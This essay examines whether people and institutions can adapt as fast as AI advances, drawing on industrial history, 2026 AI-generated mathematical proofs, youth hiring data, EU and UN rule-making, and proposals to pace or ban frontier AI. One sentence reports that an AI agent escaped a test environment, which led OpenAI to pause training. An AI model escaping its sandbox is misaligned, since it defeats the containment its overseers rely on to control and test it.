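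Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. They agree that clinical trials, which take years, are a bottleneck to curing most diseases quickly with AI. But they consider identifying the bottleneck only the start of the analysis, since regulators and researchers might find ways to make trials faster.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The 2026 statement says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". These claims are compatible because the first is about control and the second is about adaptation, but the second is close to the view that institutions aren't ready. The remaining disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is largely about how much time those institutions have to change.

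### Could AI speed up adaptation too?

AI might help people respond faster, which would raise *a*. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also hope for AI that forecasts better than human experts and warns governments about bad policies. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, proposes using AI to reinvent self-government.

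Such tools would shorten some parts of a response more than others. Suppose the country with five years' work to do spends two years on research and drafting, and three on persuading voters, passing the law and setting up an agency. Even if AI did the research and drafting instantly, the country would still need three years, and with technology moving ten times as fast, it would have only two.

The country could save more time by letting AI make the decisions, but its citizens would then give up control in much the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. AI could also make agreement harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people surrounded by persuasive machines might become suspicious of all arguments, including sound ones.

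People can avoid some of these delays by deciding in advance. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading. These halts are an exception to the second premise, because they apply rules written by people at machine speed. But regulators could write those rules because they had just seen a crash that the markets survived. After an irreversible harm, it would be too late to write rules to prevent it.

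### Did earlier warnings of overload come true?

People have coped despite similar warnings before, which gives some reason to doubt the new ones. Toffler predicted in 1970 that millions of ordinary people would face "an abrupt collision with the future" before the end of the century. He thought society was heading for a massive breakdown unless people quickly learned to control the pace of change. No such breakdown had happened by 2000. People in rich countries were living longer than in 1970, and most had adopted computers and mobile phones without obvious signs of shock.

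Writers disagree about whether Toffler was right. Colvin (2017), in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, says future shock has arguably become the predominant force in society. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, argues that the exact opposite happened and that people, not machines, caused the upheavals of the 1960s. They can disagree so completely partly because Toffler's forecast doesn't say how many people would have to be disoriented for it to count as a breakdown.

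His medical evidence was also thin. He relied on a scale by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, which assigns points to life events, such as 100 for the death of a spouse and 50 for marriage. In a study of more than 2,500 American sailors, the correlation between recent life changes and later illness was only about 0.12, so the changes explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in illness. Because the scale's highest score is for the death of a spouse, it also can't show that the speed of change matters regardless of whether the change is good or bad.

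But Toffler expected change to keep accelerating, and by Nordhaus's figures for American productivity it slowed instead. People never faced the conditions he warned about, so the fact that they coped is weak evidence that they could absorb a century of change in ten years.

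## Evidence on how fast people and institutions adapt

Historians have measured how long people took to adjust to Britain's industrial revolution and the electrification of American factories, both of which changed ordinary work. These changes happened far more slowly than the change MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from AI, but the delays in adjusting are still relevant because many of their causes had little to do with how fast the machines improved.

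### Two historical lags

Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 per cent, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named this gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Over the full period, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and real wages 2.5-fold, so wages had still not quite caught up by 1900.

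Allen thinks the new machines made capital scarce and profits high, and that wages kept pace with output only after owners had reinvested those profits for decades. Other historians dispute the size of the gap between wages and output, and Gregory Clark's figures show wages rising faster than Allen's do. Parliament took about as long to respond. It passed the first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833, 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford.

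The owners of AI may also collect most of the gains at first. Workers today have more ways to demand a share, since most British workers in 1800 could not vote and unions were illegal for much of the period. But according to Allen, the pause ended because the machines needed people to run them, so more machines eventually meant higher pay. If AI can do a whole job by itself, building more of it may not raise anyone's wages.

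Electrification was quicker. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half by the early 1920s. At first owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and the spread of motors statistically accounts for about half of that acceleration.

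Many owners had waited because their old buildings still made money. A firm that subscribes to an AI model has no steam engine to write off, though it may have old software that is almost as hard to replace. The two cases are most alike in how work is organised. A bank that gives each clerk an AI assistant and changes nothing else is much like a factory with a motor turning its old shafts. The comparison does not hold where AI delivers a finished product that needs no reorganisation, and mathematicians began to receive many such products in 2026.

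### Mathematics in 2026

In May OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Klainerman reports that the solution took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

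The 722 papers released on 6 October were much cheaper. They covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its model, a success rate of 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27 per cent.

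Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that if a human had produced one of the proofs, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026). The blog Proofs and Prompts collected other mathematicians' first reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu found that the list of solved problems included almost all the major open problems in group theory, and had expected this to happen perhaps a year later. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

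On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. One consequence is that, for any *x* above 2,657, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard smooth formula by less than

√*x* ln *x* / 8π

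For *x* = 10<sup>20</sup>, the error is at most about 18 billion in a count of more than two billion billion, so the formula is accurate to better than one part in a hundred million. Hundreds of earlier theorems had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that day all of them became unconditional. Few people had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

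#### Checking took a day

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day to check. Alpöge had written it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Such a proof can still go wrong if the code proves a slightly different statement or passes only because of a bug in the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both. They used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted. They also ran several checking programs written in different languages, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false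 proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that on the first day all 175,187 modules compiled and one independent checker finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The volunteers were fast because much of the work had been done before the proof appeared. The four criteria they applied come from a blog post dated 12 November, eight days before the proof, and Lean dates from 2013. Mathematicians were less prepared for OpenAI's October papers. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

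#### Understanding takes longer

A few days later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted this kind of delay in a lecture that summer. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises the stages he described. Someone generates a proof, then others verify it, explain it, publish it and finally incorporate it into textbooks. Tao thought AI was already strong at the first stage and improving quickly at the second. In the published lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he says the last stage is the slowest because mathematicians have to agree on the best form of a result and connect it to related mathematics.

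AI may also speed up some of the later stages. On 25 November, five days after the first version, a 76,000-line proof appeared that was about 220 times shorter than the first. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it. At forty lines a page, it would fill about 1,900 pages, slightly fewer than Klainerman and his colleagues needed to prove that certain black holes are stable. Readers could conceivably work through it, although Lean code is much harder to learn from than a well-written paper.

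#### New rules for conferences and hiring

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had to respond to AI before 2 November, when submissions for its 2027 meeting were due to close. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI now lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors could not answer questions at a conference. The 99 members of the programme committee argued over the options and voted. No author may appear on more than five papers. Every paper goes online under its authors' names, and at least one of them has to explain it in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how.

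The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC lists 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, up from 24. The videos would run for at least 555 hours. A limit of five papers per author does little when the growth comes from more people submitting, though the total might have been higher without it. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also rose, from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

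STOC will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rules keep out papers that their authors don't understand. The committee calls the rules experiments and plans to revise them for later years.

Hiring committees face a similar problem, since the number of papers a candidate has written is now a poor measure of the candidate. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement in which a group of theory faculty advise departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They also advise departments to test more carefully whether the candidate understands these works, for example through a blackboard talk.

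The practice of judging researchers on a few chosen papers predates the problem. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, explains that many European universities and research funders already do this, and that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers. American departments could therefore copy a working system. But the statement is only advice, and other sources of information about candidates are getting worse. Fortnow observes that many recommendation letters now seem to be written by AI, and expects candidates to word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees start judging those disclosures.

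Computer science departments can't wait until things are clearer to hire, because they may lose a position they leave empty this year. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports that quite a few are advertising several positions even though fewer students are choosing computer science. It advises candidates to discuss AI in their applications, since universities need people to teach their new AI degrees.

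#### What mathematicians have not solved

Doctoral training has adapted much less. Students traditionally begin by extending other people's work, and they can now ask AI to do much of that. Klainerman thinks oral exams can replace written homework fairly easily, but he sees no equally simple way to make sure doctoral students learn to think independently. Henry Bradford told Proofs and Prompts that he worries about whether bright young people will still have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Because a doctorate takes several years, universities won't know for some time whether any new form of training works.

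How to assign credit is another unsolved problem. If someone with a powerful model can finish an idea within days of hearing it in a lecture, people have a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. The French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said the October release had "annihilated" his field, has warned that the fear of losing credit this way threatens the habit of sharing unfinished work. Mathematicians would need new norms about who deserves recognition, which a committee can't create by voting.

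Some of the delay comes from how AI companies publish. Only ten of OpenAI's October proofs included the prompts, and Henry Wilton complained to Proofs and Prompts that the write-ups vary wildly in quality and that OpenAI gave mathematicians no time to prepare. Better explanations, released gradually, would have helped mathematicians keep up, even with an equally capable model.

Within a few months, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists had checked the most famous result and changed the rules of a major conference. They had not absorbed the new results or worked out how to train their successors. Adapting is also easier for them than for most of society, because computers can check proofs, the community is small, and a journal falling two years behind doesn't endanger lives.

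### Jobs and software

The clearest sign of AI's effect on the labour market is that firms are hiring fewer young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier, in the first version of this research, they had found a relative decline of 13 per cent using records from the payroll company ADP. Older workers in general had not lost their jobs in large numbers, which is why the new paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

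French data look similar. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

Those two findings are consistent. If a firm hires everyone at 22, keeps them until they turn 62 and has equal numbers of every age, workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of its staff. Cutting hiring by 19 per cent for four years would leave it with 19 per cent fewer young workers but only 1.9 per cent fewer workers overall, a change that could easily be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. Firms can adjust this way without dismissing anyone, so the people who lose most are those who would otherwise have been hired.

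According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could produce that pattern, because firms that need to save money usually stop recruiting before they lay people off.

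The Canadian result is a good reason not to attribute all youth unemployment to AI. It doesn't refute the American and French studies, which found that jobs exposed to AI did worse than others. Those jobs may have suffered for another reason, however. Technology firms, whose jobs are among the most exposed, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose. The evidence so far suggests that AI affects who gets hired in some countries, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

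Software firms adopted AI early, but more coding has not led to an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A bottleneck like those in AI research could produce this gap. If writing code takes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.3 times as fast, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade customers to use it. Some of the additional code may also be worth less. Either way, the pattern resembles the early electric factories David described. The research doesn't show whether software firms will need two years to reorganise or twenty.

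### Law and the state

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and gave the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until August 2026 or August 2027 to meet its main requirements. An amendment has since moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The first of these new dates is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

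The Commission justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards were not ready. A law may require a system to be accurate and secure, but companies need to know which tests they can use to show that it is. The bodies that write such standards rely largely on agreement among experts from many firms and countries, and they missed their deadlines.

EU lawmakers moved faster. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, in July 2026. It also added a ban on apps that use AI to create fake nude images of people, which applied from 2 December. Postponing a duty is easier than imposing one, because the affected firms are usually pleased, and a ban on a single, widely hated product needs little technical preparation. Eight months is therefore close to the fastest that AI legislation could be expected to pass in the EU, and a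 complicated law that powerful companies oppose would probably take longer.

Governments at the United Nations took 13 years to agree to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Their discussions began before the program AlphaGo had beaten a top professional Go player. The agreement came on 21 November, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, while Russia has resisted binding rules.

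The forum works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. If each of 120 governments were independently 99 per cent likely to accept a text, the chance of all of them accepting it would be only about 30 per cent, while acceptance by a majority would be practically certain. Real governments influence one another, but the example shows how much the voting rule matters.

The need for consensus explains only part of the delay, because the same forum has acted faster before. In 1995 it banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Armies expected far less from those lasers than they now expect from autonomous weapons. Diplomats could agree on a text within months if the major powers wanted one, so faster procedures alone would probably not have shortened the 13 years by much.

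### Opinion and preparedness scores

Americans' concern about AI rose quickly and then levelled off. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and was 50 per cent in 2025. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned and 16 per cent more excited, with most of the others feeling both equally.

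These surveys predate the events of 2026 and measure feelings rather than readiness. But they suggest that the public can notice a new technology within a year, much sooner than legislators can pass a law about it.

The most extensive country ranking is the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024. It scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation and legal frameworks, and rich countries generally score highest. The index helps predict which countries can adopt AI and profit from it. A high score is much weaker evidence that a government could respond in time to a dangerous use of AI, because the index mostly measures what a country has, not how quickly its officials act. Rich countries also have more to adjust to. The Fund estimated that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, compared with 26 per cent in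 low-income countries.

### Months, years and decades

| Adjusts within | Cases | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Days to months | Checking the Riemann proof, conference rules, public concern | People can act alone or through one committee |
| Years | Entry-level hiring, reorganising a firm, doctoral training, the EU's high-risk rules | Many people or firms have to change how they work, or agree on details |
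| Decades | Wages in industrial Britain, factory electrification, rules for autonomous weapons | Owners must build up or replace capital, or rival states must agree |

The number of people who have to agree explains much of the difference, and so does the harm a mistake could do. STOC's committee could adopt untested rules because it can drop them next year. A government that gives up a weapon under a treaty may struggle to recover if a rival cheats, so it has good reason to take longer.

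A fast response is also not necessarily a good one. Employers cut entry-level hiring within a few years. That may have been sensible for each firm, but it leaves young people to find another way into work and could leave the same firms short of experienced staff later. Most of the adjustments that would protect these young people, such as new forms of training and a larger share of the gains, are among the slow ones in the table.

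Most of the cases that matter for preventing irreversible harm are in the lower rows. Preventing an arms race in autonomous weapons requires rival states to agree. Stopping a small group from seizing power with AI depends on laws and habits inside armies and police forces, which also take years to change. Volunteers had spent years building Lean and its library before there was a Riemann proof to check, so the one-day check doesn't show that institutions could do these things as quickly.

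## Ways to close the gap between change and adaptation

Readiness depends on how much technology speeds up (*s*), how much people's responses speed up (*a*), how long people have before a harm becomes irreversible (*T*) and how long they need to respond (*L*). Limits on AI would lower *s*, better institutions would raise *a* or shorten *L*, and early defences would lengthen *T*. The boldest proposals would raise *a* by changing people themselves.

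### Limits on AI

On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for limits on their own industry, but they wanted to limit different things. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. They are not asking for a halt, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

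On a podcast released six days later, Altman also called for AI companies to agree on a limit to how fast AI may improve itself, though he regrets this conclusion because he is a natural "accelerationist" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Newsweek's Sanders reports that Altman doesn't expect the limit to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter".

OpenAI proposes to measure progress by *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its perplexity is

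(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next, its perplexity is 4, as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that companies can game ordinary benchmarks more easily than perplexity. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied that perplexity is a poor measure of a model's full range of abilities and that companies can game it too, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). He added that companies might simply put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks.

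Perplexity has another weakness as a basis for limits set relative to human ability. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time. Machines passed people on this measure years ago, so human performance can't show where the limit should be. Perplexity is more useful for checking whether two companies' models are about equally advanced.

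Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a new model may work on its successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports, and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström had compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50, a much smaller slowdown.

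The arithmetic largely supports him. Engineers keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's extra speed. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. Engineers would then get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in 9.3 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would lose them 4.7 days per generation, or four weeks over six generations. With a 75-day wait, the loss over six generations would be five months.

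The AI Futures Project's more detailed model gives similar results. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) projects that a 14-day wait would postpone the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone it by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. A few months might be enough to finish a security audit, but few legislatures could pass a major law in that time.

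Others want to ban the development of superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. Its signatories include Hinton and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, and experts who disagree as widely as Hinton and LeCun may never reach one. Its supporters can reply that nobody should build a machine that might kill everyone while experts still disagree about its safety, and that the ban would still allow useful, less powerful AI.

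Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had set safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

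Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits. This is a serious objection because the bill's definition of superintelligence is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Supporters might defend the low threshold as a safety margin, but they would then have to explain what should happen to models that millions of people use. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

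| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | AI's capability relative to people | Not stated |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A government agency, with evaluators inside companies |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All development of superintelligence, until two conditions hold | Not stated |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building or deploying AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks | A new federal department |

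### Inspectors and rivals

Inspectors can check some limits from outside. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which shows up in satellite images and electricity use, and only a few firms make the most advanced chips. Lifland therefore favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

However, a fixed cap would gradually lose its effect. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, after three years a company could get as much from the permitted computing as it once got from 27 times that amount. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. They can't enforce a waiting period from outside the company, because they need to know which model its engineers are using. That requires evaluators inside the company, such as those Anthropic has admitted from the nonprofit METR.

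Rivalry is the hardest objection to answer. Pachocki says that AI companies want to slow down, but that a company that slowed down alone would hand control of the technology to whoever didn't. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the company said this came "at a real competitive cost".

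Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also pause, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Both men may be sincere, but nobody will pause if everyone waits for the others to go first. A law can solve this problem among firms in one country, but between countries, each side would need to believe that inspectors would catch the other if it cheated.

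The more a state could gain by cheating, the better inspectors must be at catching it. Suppose a state loses 4 units if inspectors catch it and gains 1 if they don't. The state can expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. If the gain is control of the world, worth 100 units, the chance has to exceed 96 per cent. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce while superintelligence still seems distant, and the declarations of 2026 suggest that this time may be running out.

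Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States needs a deal in any case. He would pause at once to show that America was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Lifland is right that a short lead doesn't leave time for many years of safety research, but his plan still depends on China's cooperation. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of mutual inspection.

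Another question is who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A shared limit on the pace of development could protect its lead. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but admitted that the company didn't know how to design a process for this. OpenAI's latest proposal still leaves that open.

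### Faster institutions and earlier defences

Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time. Legislators can shorten this delay by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a response. The trigger can be an outcome, such as high unemployment, so they don't have to foresee how AI might cause it. American law already extends unemployment benefits in states where joblessness rises far enough, whatever the reason. Countries could use the same method to make larger payments if AI replaced many workers at once.

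A basic income would go further. In the largest American trial, which Altman helped to fund, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. The larger payments reduced employment by about two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week, so critics who feared that people would stop working were mostly wrong. But paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of national output. The trial also couldn't show what happens when most people lose their jobs at the same time, because it took place in an ordinary economy.

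Defences built early can give slow institutions more time. American scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years before Covid, which helped Moderna design its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence and inject the first volunteer about nine weeks later. The main objection is that defenders must protect everything, while an attacker needs only one gap. But some defences work against threats nobody has identified, such as good air filters, which remove many kinds of germ.

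In an example from 2026, Anthropic says its training delay let it move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The number gives little indication of how serious the problems were, but the example shows that even a modest delay can be useful if people have work ready to do. Kapoor and colleagues consider such societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

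AI could also help people agree, which is often the slowest part of a political response. In 2024 Google DeepMind published experiments with the "Habermas Machine", a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement its members might all accept. The members criticise the draft and the system revises it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion.

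This is promising, though 56 per cent is only a small advantage and the groups had no power to decide anything. Whoever trains the mediator could also push groups towards a preferred answer. Letting members vote on the final text reduces that danger, but a skilful mediator can still influence what they vote for. Governments could start with local decisions that are easy to reverse and compare the results with those of human mediators.

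### Changing the humans

Vinge hoped in 1993 that intelligence amplification would be safer than pure AI, because people would take part in the change instead of watching it. He also thought it would be easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. But after listing his proposals, he admitted he wasn't sure they were safe. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. The later history of such teams is discouraging, because the human partner soon had little to add.

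Robin Hanson objected that once people have used the easy methods of raising intelligence, further gains will get harder. In embryo selection, for example, each tenfold increase in the number of embryos adds less than the one before. Suppose one couple's embryos differ in genetic potential with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, and a perfect test, which doesn't exist, could measure it. The best of 10 embryos would be about 11.5 points above the average, the best of 100 about 18.8, and the best of 1,000 about 24.3.

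Advocates can answer that 10 extra IQ points for millions of people might still improve science and government, and that cleverer people might find better ways to raise intelligence. This loop resembles the one in an intelligence explosion, but each cycle takes as long as a child takes to grow up. A baby born in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

Brain implants could help adults sooner. So far they restore lost abilities and don't improve healthy minds. Neuralink, Musk's implant company, reported in January 2026 that 21 people with severe paralysis had joined its trials. The implant lets them control a computer by thought. It has 1,024 electrodes, roughly one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. In a 2023 study at Stanford University, a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute through a different implant, compared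 with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The patients benefit greatly, but Kurzweil's merger would require devices that expand people's ability to think.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that a faster connection between brain and computer would help healthy people much, since their eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. People are slow because they need time to understand what they see. An implant that added memory or reasoning would avoid this objection, but engineers would first have to learn how the brain stores and combines ideas.

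### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans if superintelligence arrives: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people would live apart from the new minds, much as a closed society shuts out progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, they would live alongside far more capable machines, perhaps comfortably, but their lives would be less significant. Under integration, they would become superintelligent too.

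Chalmers prefers integration, but he thinks it would eventually require people to give up their biological brains. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three methods. Destructive uploading freezes the brain, scans it layer by layer and runs the result on a computer. Gradual uploading replaces neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves the original alive. All three are far off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves.

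Even a perfect upload might not be conscious. Chalmers argues that it would be, and considers what would happen to experience if a person's neurons were gradually replaced. It would be strange if consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced. If it faded slowly, the person would lose colours or sounds while still insisting that nothing had changed, and would be badly out of touch with their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would most probably remain.

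Chalmers's argument is a good reason to think that uploads would be conscious, though no test could confirm it, because an upload would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. A sceptic can object that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, since rare patients who are blind after brain damage insist that they can see. But those patients usually have other damage that explains the mistake, whereas the person in Chalmers's example reasons normally.

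A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines copying a man called Dave into a computer without harming him, and calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. It is natural to say BioDave is Dave, with the right to his house and his friends, and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see why destroying the original would make him Dave.

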